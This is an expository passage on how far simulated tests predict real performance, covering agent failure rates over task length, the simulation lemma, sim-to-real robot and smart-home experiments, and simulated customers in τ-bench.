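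Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that AI agents' results fitted reasonably well with a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need to do the task. The results came from 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and were collected by Kwa and colleagues at the research organisation METR. On that model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that finishes half of all one-hour tasks will finish a quarter of two-hour ones.

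Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the probability of success on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*s*)ᵏ), where *s* sets the agent's overall range. When *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on, and the estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6. At *k* = 0.6, the agent that finishes half of one-hour tasks would finish about 35% of two-hour ones. It would also do worse on very short tasks than a constant rate implies.

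*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such curves cannot establish how the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose that half the tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.5% per step and the other half a constant rate of 2.5%. Average success over 20 steps is 75%. An evaluator who assumed a single constant rate would predict 6% over 200 steps, but the actual average is 19%, nearly all of it from the easier tasks. The failure rate appears to decline because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, even though no task gets easier as it goes on.

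Zhao also tested the network model's assumption that a step is equally hard wherever it occurs. In four experiments with two open reasoning models, Zhao asked a model to carry out a set number of steps or twice as many, and compared its accuracy on the steps both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the instructions. The tasks were artificial, but the result is a reason not to estimate failures on long tasks by scaling up the failure rate from short tests.

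In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) conclude from 23,392 runs of ten open models that success falls faster than the formula predicts, but their evidence is weaker than that suggests. They treat tasks that take a person 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long as tasks that take up to five minutes, so they predict success on the longer tasks by raising each model's success rate on the shorter ones to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B, this predicts 33%, and the observed rate was 22%. But the same calculation with their other figures shows that eight of the ten models did better on the longer tasks than predicted. DeepSeek V3, for example, had a predicted rate of 74% and succeeded on 85%.

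Part of the problem is that the time a task takes a person is a poor measure of how many steps it takes an agent. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task of 45 to 60 minutes may take an agent only four to eight actions, while a software task of the same length takes 15 to 25. From their shortest tasks to their longest, the average score, which gives credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

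The results show that a ranking on short tasks may not hold on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air did about as well as the three best models on tasks of up to five minutes. On tasks of two hours or more, it succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 80% to 83% for the other three.

An average can also hide large differences between runs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test where agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. The survey treats independent failures as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law, which seems the right way to use the formula here. The formula shows how quickly a small error can grow, but it doesn't reliably predict how a particular agent will perform.

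Errors do not always compound over a long task, because an agent may catch its own mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes breaking a task into steps so small that a model is likely to get each one right, and no wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. A simpler version makes three independent attempts at each step and takes the majority answer, so a step fails only if at least two attempts fail. If each attempt fails 0.5% of the time in the test and 1.5% in use, the chance of completing 200 steps without a failure rises from 37% to 98.5% in the test and from 5% to 87.5% in use.

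The evaluator's forecast is much closer to the truth in that case, but the distortion in each step is worse. The majority answer is wrong about nine times as often in use as in the test, compared with three times for a single attempt. The calculation also assumes that the three attempts fail independently. If a misleading record in the real payment system causes all three to make the same mistake, voting won't help.

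### How far off can a simulation be?

A theorem from reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards, puts a ceiling on this kind of error. The theorem is known as the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps:

|*V* − *W*| ≤ *rH* + *dH*(*H* − 1)/4

*V* is the agent's expected total reward in the real setting, and *W* is its expected total reward in the simulation. *H* is the number of steps, each of which earns a reward between 0 and 1. *r* is the largest error in the simulated reward for any step. *d* is the largest error in the simulated probabilities of what happens next, where the error for each situation is the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next situation. The agent must follow the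 same policy in both settings, meaning it chooses each action with the same probability in the same situation.

Wrong probabilities can do more damage than wrong rewards as tasks get longer. A wrong reward, such as a mistaken penalty for an error, adds at most *r* to the loss at each step, so doubling the length of the task doubles the possible loss. A wrong probability can send the agent into a situation that affects all the remaining steps, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the bound on the loss.

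In the example with failure rates of 0.5% and 1.5%, the probabilities of carrying on and of failing each differ by 0.01, so *d* = 0.02. If the agent earns one point in both settings for each step it starts without having failed, then *r* = 0.

| Steps | Maximum score | Lemma's limit on the error | Lobel and Parr's tighter limit | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 200 | 199 | 113 | 63 |

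For 20 steps the lemma is informative. For 200 it says only that the error is no more than 199 points out of a possible 200. Lobel and Parr trace this looseness to the standard proof, which lets the simulation misplace the same amount of probability afresh at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. Their own formula avoids this by tracking how much the real and simulated probabilities still overlap:

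|*V* − *W*| ≤ *H* − (1 − *r*)(2/*d*)(1 − (1 − *d*/2)ᴴ)

They also construct a case that reaches the discounted form of this limit, which shows that it cannot be tightened without further assumptions. In this example, the error would equal the limit if no steps failed in one setting and 1% failed in the other. *d* would still be 0.02, so the limit has to cover that case.

The better-known form of the lemma is for tasks with no fixed end. It multiplies each reward by a discount factor *γ*, slightly below 1, for every step of delay, and limits the error to *r*/(1 − *γ*) + *γd*/(2(1 − *γ*)²). *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes 1/(1 − *γ*) as the effective horizon, which takes the place of the number of steps. With *γ* = 0.995 the effective horizon is 200, and the limit on the error from *d* = 0.02 is 398, although no agent could score more than 200.

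The lemma also helps with choosing between agents. Lobel and Parr show that the real score of the policy that does best in the simulation will fall short of the best available by at most twice the limit. For the 20-step task that is about 3.6 points out of 20, so the choice could still be poor.

These are worst-case guarantees, and evaluators will rarely be able to apply them directly. The largest error in any situation determines *d*, even if the agent almost never meets that situation, and the lemma does not account for errors that cancel out. An evaluator also has to know *d*, or an upper limit on it, which requires information from the real setting. If a simulator is built from an older agent's records, those records may contain little about the situations that the new agent will reach. For this case, the survey describes a second version of the lemma that adds a term for how differently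 the new agent behaves.

Better mathematics will not remove most of these limits. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites Lobel and Parr's result as a reason to change how researchers train simulators, rather than to look for a tighter version of the lemma.

### Why more runs do not help

As with the four-step refund task, more sandbox runs narrow the margin of error but don't correct the estimate. Suppose the agent succeeds in 905 of 1,000 sandbox runs of the 20-step task. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), where *q* is the observed success rate and *n* is the number of runs. Here the margin is 1.8 percentage points, so the evaluator reports a success rate between 88.7% and 92.3%, while the rate in deployment is 74%.

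The evaluator's total error is the sum of chance error and bias. Chance error is the difference between the observed rate and the rate that endless sandbox runs would give. Bias is the difference between that sandbox rate and the rate in deployment. The average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance, which measures chance error and halves when the number of runs doubles. Here the bias is 16.5 points, however many runs there are.

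A handful of real cases can therefore be worth more than any number of simulated ones. With seven real trials, the typical error from chance alone would be about 16.6 points, roughly the same as the error after endless runs in this sandbox. The seven trials also have the advantage of looking uncertain. If the agent succeeded in five of them, a standard interval for its success rate would run from about 36% to 92%, and nobody would mistake that for a precise answer. (Evaluators can also combine real and simulated runs, which usually makes better use of both.)

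Statisticians have seen the same thing with real data. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes how a language model labelled job postings as remote or not, and researchers used the labels to estimate how remote jobs differ from others. The 95% intervals contained the right answer about 95% of the time at every sample size when the labels were correct, but with the model's labels they contained it less than 10% of the time at 10,000 postings and never at 35,618. Coverage fell because the larger sample made the intervals narrower, while the model's mistakes were no worse than before.

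Biased sampling has the same effect, even if the simulation is perfect. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) used conversations in which people had rated every chatbot response. They drew samples that contained rejected responses at about twice the normal rate, then estimated average satisfaction as if they had sampled at random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the intervals missed the true average far more often than they should have. Kawano and colleagues cite the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's point that larger biased samples make us more confident in wrong answers.

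Political polls show how fast the false confidence can grow. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports that if people's willingness to respond is related to how they vote, and the poll reaches a fixed share of the electorate, the error grows with the square root of the sample size when measured in standard errors. The error in the evaluator's sandbox result grows in the same way. The true rate is about 18 standard errors from the estimate after 1,000 runs and about 56 after 10,000.

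Agreement between graders protects against distorted distances no better than agreement between runs does. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that graders who agree perfectly about a distorted simulation have only agreed about the distortion. People who tour a virtual building repeatedly may have a similar problem. *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* reports that Warren expects the lengths in a person's mental graph to become more accurate with repeated exposure to a place. If the place is a distorted copy, those lengths will presumably come to match the copy.

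An evaluator can sometimes discover the bias without running the agent in the real setting. If the company's records show that 1.5% of requests to its payment system fail, the evaluator can set the sandbox to the same failure rate and get an estimate close to 74%. This works only if the sandbox's failure rate was the source of the error, and if the agent itself makes mistakes no more often with real customers than in the sandbox.

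## Do simulated results hold for robots and home devices?

A few real runs might have shown that the sandbox's failure rate for the 20-step task was wrong. Robotics researchers can make that kind of check fairly easily. They scan a room, send a simulated robot through the virtual copy, and send a real robot on the same trips.

### Robots that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* proposed judging simulators by their correlation with reality and tested the idea. The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three ways, scanned each arrangement to make a virtual copy, and ran nine navigation programs on the same trips in the room and the copy. A trip succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal. The 405 real trips took about 40 hours.

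With settings close to those of a public competition in 2019, simulated and real success rates had a correlation of only 0.18. Nearly all the programs succeeded almost every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. The correlation was 0.60 for a second score that also rewarded short paths, but ranking the programs by their simulated scores still put 9 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order.

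One cause was a shortcut that existed only in the simulation. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot stops. Some programs had learned to steer into obstacles and slide round them. The simulator also counted each step as a straight line from its start to its end, so a slide round a corner could appear shorter than any path open to a real robot. The room's dimensions were about right, but the route structure was wrong, as if the simulated four-junction building had a doorway that the real one lacks.

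The researchers then tried the simulator with sliding on or off and with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Simulated and real results agreed best with sliding off and no random error. The correlation rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the path score, and the number of wrongly ordered pairs fell from nine to five. The average gap between simulated and real path scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, also fell from 0.14 to 0.05.

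These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings that best fitted the same nine programs and the same real trips. Real robots make random movement errors, so the success of the error-free setting suggests that the simulated errors were the wrong kind. However, later researchers adopted the main correction. *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) describes switching sliding off for this reason.

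### From simulated homes to real ones

Removing one exploit did not make simulated scores trustworthy in general. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) sent a robot into six unfamiliar homes to find objects such as a couch or a toilet. They ran 60 searches with each of three kinds of program. A classical program maps the home and heads for the nearest unexplored area. A modular program also builds a map, but has learned where each kind of object is likely to be. An end-to-end program uses a single neural network to turn camera images into movements.

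The modular program succeeded in 81% of searches in simulation and 90% in the real homes, the classical program in 78% and 80%, and the end-to-end program in 77% and 23%. The simulation ranked the three programs correctly, but the gaps between them were too small for anyone to predict how far the end-to-end program's success rate would drop in the real homes.

The 77% and 23% seem to come from different versions of the end-to-end program, though. Gervet and colleagues first tried four versions, with ten searches each, in one home and a scanned copy of it. They took the fourth version to the six homes, but the 77% matches the first version's result.

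| Program | Simulated benchmark | Copy of one home | The real home |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, version 1 | 77% | 80% | 0% |
| End-to-end, version 2 | 71% | 70% | 0% |
| End-to-end, version 3 | 61% | 60% | 10% |
| End-to-end, version 4 | 48% | 50% | 30% |
| Modular | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% | 90% |

The end-to-end version that did best in simulation never succeeded in the real home, and the one that did worst in simulation did best there. The simulated success rate was clearly too high for version 1, which succeeded in eight of ten simulated searches and none of the real ones. The reversed ranking is less certain, because a difference as large as zero versus three successes in ten would arise by chance about one time in five.

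The copy had the rooms and furniture in the right places, but its images differed from real ones. Versions 1 and 2 recognised objects with software trained on simulated images, and the accuracy score of such software fell from 0.45 on simulated images to 0.10 on real ones. An end-to-end program interprets a new image at every step, so its mistakes accumulate over a search. The copy therefore preserved the routes but badly understated how often the program would misinterpret images. The modular and classical programs used recognition software trained on ordinary photographs, and they planned on a map, which looks much the same in both settings.

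Even for the modular program, whose overall performance in simulation looked about right, the simulation was a poor guide to what needed fixing. More than half of its simulated failures came from misrecognised objects, and most of the rest from flaws in the scanned floor. In the real homes, none of the six failures came from misrecognition, and five came from the depth sensor, which the simulator modelled as perfect. As with the paper map in Savino and colleagues' virtual streets, the total was fairly accurate because larger errors partly cancelled out.

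### Scenes rebuilt from video

Simulated images have improved a great deal since then. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns a two-to-five-minute video into a realistic simulated scene, using a printed board to help set the scale. It reports an average correlation of 0.9 between robot control programs' simulated and real scores. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (Verma, Cilio and colleagues, 2026) notes that this average covers four programs in six environments, and that the lowest correlation was 0.81.

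Four programs are very few for a correlation, since four unrelated pairs of scores would reach 0.9 about one time in 20. The correlation was at least 0.81 in all six environments, which is much more convincing, although the same programs appeared in each. Jain and colleagues give the programs some extra training on simulated images before testing them, so the programs they test are not quite the ones that would run on the real robot.

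A correlation doesn't show whether a ranking error matters, so Jain and colleagues also use mean maximum rank violation. For each program, they find the largest difference in real performance between it and any program that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then average these differences over all programs. Suppose three programs succeed 80%, 60% and 55% of the time. If the simulator swaps the last two, the result is (0 + 5 + 5) / 3, or 3.3 percentage points. If it swaps the first and last, the result is 23.3 points.

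*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports a simpler test of ranking, which compared two programs. In eight of nine combinations of scene and task, the program that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot. Guessing would do that well about 2% of the time if the nine comparisons were independent, but they probably weren't, since one program may have been better overall.

Soft objects such as ropes are harder to simulate. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compares versions of the same program saved at different points in training, with 16 to 27 trials of each. On a toy-packing task, one program's success rate peaked after 5,000 rounds of training and had fallen sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and in reality. For some other programs, the simulation showed the right trend but the wrong success rates, so it was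 more reliable for ranking versions than for predicting how often each would succeed.

The same work includes one of the few tests in which researchers changed only one kind of quantity. The simulated rope consists of many small springs, each with its own stiffness. Verma and colleagues report that giving all the springs the same stiffness raised the rank violation on a rope-routing task from 0.174 to 0.248. This means the simulation ranked programs less accurately, even though the rope could still go everywhere it could before.

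### One workstation, copied twice

Verma and colleagues built two simulated copies of a two-armed robot's workstation from the same photographs and video to test how much a copy's quality matters. For the careful copy, they used a printed board to set each object's size and estimated its weight and friction. For the cruder copy, they judged sizes by eye and left weight and friction at the software's defaults. They tested two programs, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, on five tasks, with 200 trials on the real robot and 200 in each copy.

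The careful copy's average scores were off by 7.0 percentage points, compared with 17.5 for the cruder one. Its scores also correlated more strongly with the real ones (0.90 against 0.51), but with only ten pairings of task and program, this difference could be chance. The table shows the only two tasks on which one program was clearly better in the real trials.

| Task and program | Real robot | Careful copy | Cruder copy |
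|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cup, MolmoAct2 | 59.0% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| Moving a cup, π0.5 | 36.5% | 37.5% | 2.5% |
| Stacking blocks, MolmoAct2 | 11.7% | 25.8% | 42.5% |
| Stacking blocks, π0.5 | 20.0% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

(The figures are average scores as a share of the maximum, with credit for partly finished work.)

Both copies ranked the programs correctly for the cup and wrongly for the blocks. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the level of the scores but provides little evidence about ranking. With MolmoAct2, the real robot scored zero in 13 of its 20 attempts to stack the blocks, yet no simulated attempt in either copy scored zero. Changing the gripper friction, camera exposure and control settings did not remove this difference. Verma and colleagues suspect that the simulated arm responds to commands differently from the real one. An evaluator who doesn't know the cause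 could still correct the level of the scores with a few paired real trials, as a method called SureSim does.

The cruder copy had a structural fault as well as errors in quantities such as size, weight and friction. For collisions, it treated the hollows of bowls and mugs as solid, so one bowl could not sit properly inside another. MolmoAct2 earned 60% of the points for stacking bowls in reality, 52% in the careful copy and 34% in the cruder one. Because the two copies differed in so many ways, the experiment cannot show how much harm the wrong quantities did by themselves.

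Verma and colleagues also have a conflict of interest, because they work for Kaedim, which paid for the real trials and whose software built the careful copy. An outside firm ran and graded those trials, which lessens the concern. But Verma and colleagues built the cruder copy themselves, and used one photograph of each object, while the *PolaRiS* method uses several.

They also nearly missed that six complete sets of their own simulated trials had used the wrong camera height. The error did not show in the scores, and they found it only because they had written software to compare the settings of every run.

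### Does a more realistic picture help?

*ReVeal* (2026) reports that rebuilt scenes that match photographs of the real place more closely tend to agree better with real robot results. The strength of this association varied with the measure of visual match, from 0.60 for one based on how a neural network processes images to 0.51 for a pixel-by-pixel comparison and 0.23 for a comparison of local patterns.

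*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 world models, which generate video of what would happen if a robot took certain actions. Visual quality was only weakly to moderately correlated with usefulness for producing training data, planning actions and evaluating control programs, as summarised in the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026). For evaluation, *WorldArena* compared the world models' results with those of a conventional simulator, not a real robot. The finding is a good reason not to choose a preview by its looks, but it doesn't directly show how well realistic previews predict reality.

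The same survey describes a video model that predicted fairly well which conditions would be harder for a robot program, with a correlation of 0.86 for the strongest program, but underestimated how often programs succeed. Here too, the relative results were more accurate than the predicted success rates.

Small visual differences can still ruin a particular system's performance. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for connected devices in which an AI agent plays the video game Breakout on another computer, using a camera to see the game and an emulated keyboard to control it. They scaled scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. An agent trained in simulation scored 11.6 in simulation and 0.02 on the real equipment.

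The simulated game waits for the agent to choose a move, while the real game carries on, and each real key press lasts 116 milliseconds. This difference in timing could lower the agent's score, but the experiment can't show by how much, because the camera images alone made the agent useless. Zhou and colleagues tried an intermediate set-up in which the agent saw camera images but the game still waited, and the slightly blurred and darkened picture was enough to reduce its score to 0.006.

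Agents trained on camera images were just as fragile. Shifting the picture by five pixels cut one agent's score from 0.65 to 0.02 and another's from 0.49 to 0.02. Zhou and colleagues trained only one agent for each set-up, on a single game, so these results are evidence about how well agents score, not how they rank against each other. As in Gervet and colleagues' tests in homes, the steps of the task were right, but the agent misread what it saw far more often than in simulation.

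### Smart lights that took time to go out

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that timing was the simulator's main fault. The experiment ran the same commands in SimuHome, an existing smart-home simulator, and in a real home where a camera monitored the lights. It had no simulated user, so odd human behaviour could not explain any difference. The simulator passed all 240 trials of switching lights on or off, but whether the real lights passed depended on what counted as success.

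| What counted as success | Failures in the real home, out of 240 |
|---|---|
| The command has taken effect as soon as it returns | 240 |
| The software reports the new state after a set delay | 20 |
| The camera sees the new state after a set delay | 42 |
| The light is in the right state once it has settled | 0 |

The set delays were as short as a twentieth of a second. All 42 failures the camera recorded occurred when lights were being switched off and the check came within a quarter of a second of the command. The lights were off a moment later, so a check of the settled state missed every failure.

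The simulator got the steps, their order and the final result right, but the time between command and effect wrong. None of these experiments comes closer to a virtual building with the right doors and the wrong corridor lengths. It tests level, since no agents were competing. Anyone relying on the simulator would have expected no failures, but the camera showed them in 17.5% of trials. That percentage depends on the chosen delays, and would have been zero if every check had waited a second.

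A light that takes a quarter of a second to go out does no harm, but other delays were much longer. After someone switched a television on by hand, the home's software kept reporting the old state, in two cases for at least about 160 seconds, and an agent relying on that report would have been wrong for as long. A door sensor also miscounted, recording 85 changes instead of 40 when Zhan and colleagues opened and closed the door 20 times.

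### Forecasting which passes will fail

Zhan and colleagues then tried to predict which passes in the preview would fail in the real home. They grouped their trials by the definition of success, by details such as whether the light was going on or off, and by path, meaning the chain of devices from trigger to effect. For a group with *n* passes in the preview, *k* of which failed in the real home, they estimated the risk of failure as (*k* + ½) / (*n* + 1). The added terms keep the estimate for a small group from being exactly zero, so ten passes with no failures give an estimated risk of 4.5%.

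They built this risk profile from trials in which the system controlled lights directly, and from software-only trials in which a door sensor triggered a lamp. They then used the profile, unchanged, to forecast failures with a real door sensor and a real lamp, a path they had never measured physically. Where the profile had no data for a group, they used the rate for a broader one. The forecast could therefore draw on patterns found with other lights, such as that early checks tend to fail when a light is turning off.

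The table compares forecasts by their Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass).

| Forecast | First test, 36 trials | Second test, 96 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the pass (1% risk of failure) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
| Average failure rate for the path and delay | 0.162 | 0.200 |
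| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Each device's usual delays | 0.164 | 0.034 |

The profile beat the path average in all 11 sessions of the two tests. The path average was easy to beat because it ignored both the definition of success and whether the light was going on or off. A harder comparison is a forecast that gives the overall failure rate, known in advance, for every trial. The scores in the table are consistent with forecasts of what the camera recorded, which was 7 failures in the first test and 31 in the second. On that basis, the constant forecast would have scored about 0.16 and 0.22. The profile did clearly better, so it contained some information about which trials would fail.

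In the second test, when curtains controlled the light in the room, a simple record of each device's usual delays did even better than the profile in seven of the eight sessions. But six of the eight sessions had identical results, so the test was less extensive than it looks. In the first test, under natural light, the profile did better than the record, but the difference could be chance. Anyone who can measure the delays in the home where the agent will work should probably do that first.

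The passes on the door-sensor path came from the home's real control software connected to virtual devices, not from SimuHome. The forecasts therefore show that a profile can predict when that software's passes will fail with real devices, but they don't show that it can do this for SimuHome's passes on a new path.

A second simulator did not help find the failures. Zhan and colleagues compared it with SimuHome on 160 of the recorded trials, and the results matched whenever both simulators produced one. Both missed the same failures, as graders can when they agree about a distorted simulation.

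Zhan and colleagues found no failures in 200 trials at two other sites, an office and a second home, when they checked the reported or settled state. The switches there report a change only after the device confirms it, which removes one source of error. The cameras at these sites could not time changes shorter than a second, so brief failures like the 42 may still have occurred. Nobody used the risk profile at either site, so its forecasts remain untested outside the home where Zhan and colleagues built it.

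## Do simulated results hold for AI agents that deal with people and software?

The smart-light experiment involved no users, but the refund agent deals with customers, who are harder to simulate than lamps. Developers often test such an agent with a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer.

τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind, imitates customer service at an online shop and an airline. Each task gives the simulated customer a goal and some conditions. In one, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a model with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home, but will exchange only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. The agent has a database of orders and products, tools for reading and changing it, and a policy that it must follow. It can't see the customer's instructions, so it has to find out what the customer wants by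 talking. At the end, a program checks whether the database has reached exactly the right state and whether the agent gave the customer all the required information.

A simulated customer may go through much the same steps as a real one would, but be more patient or explain the problem more clearly. The simulated patience and clarity, like the corridor lengths in the four-junction building, can be wrong even when the steps are right.

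### Putting people in the customer's place

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent, GPT-4o, completed 67.0% of the 115 shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. Results with two other customer models fell in between. Each figure averages only three runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a nine-percentage-point gap, which an evaluator using one simulated customer would have missed.

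The researchers then replaced the simulated customer with people. They first ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The simulated success rate on these 18 tasks was 50% by design. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups. Each person carried out four of the tasks by chatting with the agent.

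| Who played the customer | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulation at each difficulty level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | – |
| White Americans, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Black Americans, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Indians aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenyans aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigerians aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

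For the white Americans, the simulation predicted the overall success rate almost exactly, but only because larger errors cancelled out. Across all the American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the hardest tasks, which it had failed in every simulated run. On moderately hard tasks, with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded in only 39.0%. A company whose customers brought mostly moderately hard requests would have got a forecast that was much too optimistic.

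Part of the surprise on the hardest tasks may be chance. The researchers picked these tasks from 115 because the agent had failed all five simulated runs, but an agent that completes a task 30% of the time still has about a one-in-six chance of failing five in a row (0.7⁵). In a repeat of the simulation, the agent would probably have completed some of them. Chance is a worse explanation for the drop on the moderately hard tasks. The average simulated success rate over all the shop tasks was about 68%, so the agent should, if anything, have done slightly better on a second try at tasks picked for a score of 60%. But each difficulty level had only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of the drop.

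The same problem affects an experiment in which Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, and the researchers took this as evidence that the test is sensitive to the customer's manner. However, a task with a 50% chance of success would change level about 75% of the time if it were run another five times, even if the customer's instructions stayed the same.

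The gap between the two American groups is better established than the differences between countries, which were not statistically significant. It remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, and it was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people). With the Black participants, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details. The groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the study cannot show that dialect caused the gap.

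The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who was at fault. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the failures with people. People caused most of the failures in their own conversations, for example by misunderstanding something or following only part of the instructions. A developer who studied the simulated failures would have worked on how the agent carries out requests, although the more common problem with people was working out what a confused customer wanted. Some of that confusion may come from the experiment, though, because the participants were acting out somebody else's errand, and customers with a problem of their own would probably take more care.

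### Are simulated customers too easy?

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in τ-bench, with three different people doing each of its 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Most of the general-purpose models that played customers were easier for the agent than people were, and it succeeded in 77.8% of the conversations with the easiest one.

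The table compares how people and one of the simulated customers behaved.

| Share of the customer's messages that… | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| suggest a change of approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

In one task, a customer had to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode. GPT-4o, playing the customer, replied in full sentences and finished in three turns. A person with the same task typed fragments, answered only what the agent asked, and took eight turns. The agent had to complete the same steps with both customers, but getting the information from the person took more work.

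Zhou, Sun and colleagues summarise such differences in an index of how closely a simulated customer resembles people. They score each behaviour as 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*), where *M* is the simulated figure and *H* the human one, so a perfect match scores 100. GPT-4o scores 48 for politeness. They then average the scores within each of four kinds of behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives, requests for clarification, and reactions to trouble. The index is the average of these four scores and two more, one for how well the simulation predicts the agent's success and one for how closely the simulated customer's ratings of the agent match people's. One group of people compared with another scores 92.7, and the best simulated customer, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

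An evaluator who wants to forecast success should use the prediction score rather than the index. With GPT-4o as the customer, the predicted success rate was off by 9.6 points on average across five levels of difficulty. When the researchers used one group of people to predict another group's results, the error was 8.1 points, roughly what chance alone would produce with so few conversations at each level. GPT-4o therefore predicted the agent's success about as well as a second group of people did, even though its style was among the least human of the 16 simulated customers in the main comparison. Other models did worse, with errors of up to 22 points.

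Making a simulated customer more lifelike can make its predictions worse. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, and show frustration when things went wrong. Its politeness moved towards the human level, but it now expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did. The error in predicted success rose from 18 points to 29. This was one small trial of one prompt, and a better prompt might work, but the result fits the finding from robot tests that a simulator's visual realism is only a rough guide to its usefulness.

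Four of the simulated customers were models that other teams had trained to imitate users or human conversation. The agent did worse with all four than with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues think this was because the models were bad at following the instructions for the role, not because they were realistically difficult customers. One sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. An evaluator who relied on such a model would underestimate the agent because of the simulated customer's mistakes.

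The human success rate may be a little too high as a forecast for deployment, where the agent has to deal with even the worst customers. The researchers used a language model to screen the conversations and discarded those in which the participant had played the customer badly.

Neither study shows whether tests with simulated customers rank agents correctly, because each tested only one agent with people. Skill at drawing information out of people helps an agent little when a simulated customer volunteers everything, so the simulation might hide an advantage the agent would have in deployment.

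### Who decides whether the agent succeeded?

The scoring program can also distort the result. In the human conversations, participants judged 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it marked as passes to be failures or only partial successes. Participants therefore counted at most about 68% of the conversations as successful. That is close to the program's rate of 63.6%, even though the program and the participants often disagreed about which conversations had succeeded.

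The participants were not always right. A customer can leave happy with a refund that the agent never entered in the database, and only the program would detect the error. But the program accepts only one final state, so it can fail an agent that solved the problem in another acceptable way. It can also pass an agent that did nothing useful. Caban cites an audit of agent tests in which agents that took no action passed 38% of airline booking tasks.

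A language model was also a poor substitute for customers' opinions. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, but its ratings for task completion were slightly lower. A company relying on those ratings would have overestimated how satisfied its customers would be.

Caban argues that the losses from faults in the tasks, the simulated users and the grading multiply. If these faults remove 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid information, less than 42% remains. Caban offers this as a rough bound rather than a theorem. Faults that push a score in opposite directions can partly cancel, as they did in the overall rates above, so the calculation is more useful for judging how much to trust a score than for estimating its error.

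### When the test leaves somebody out

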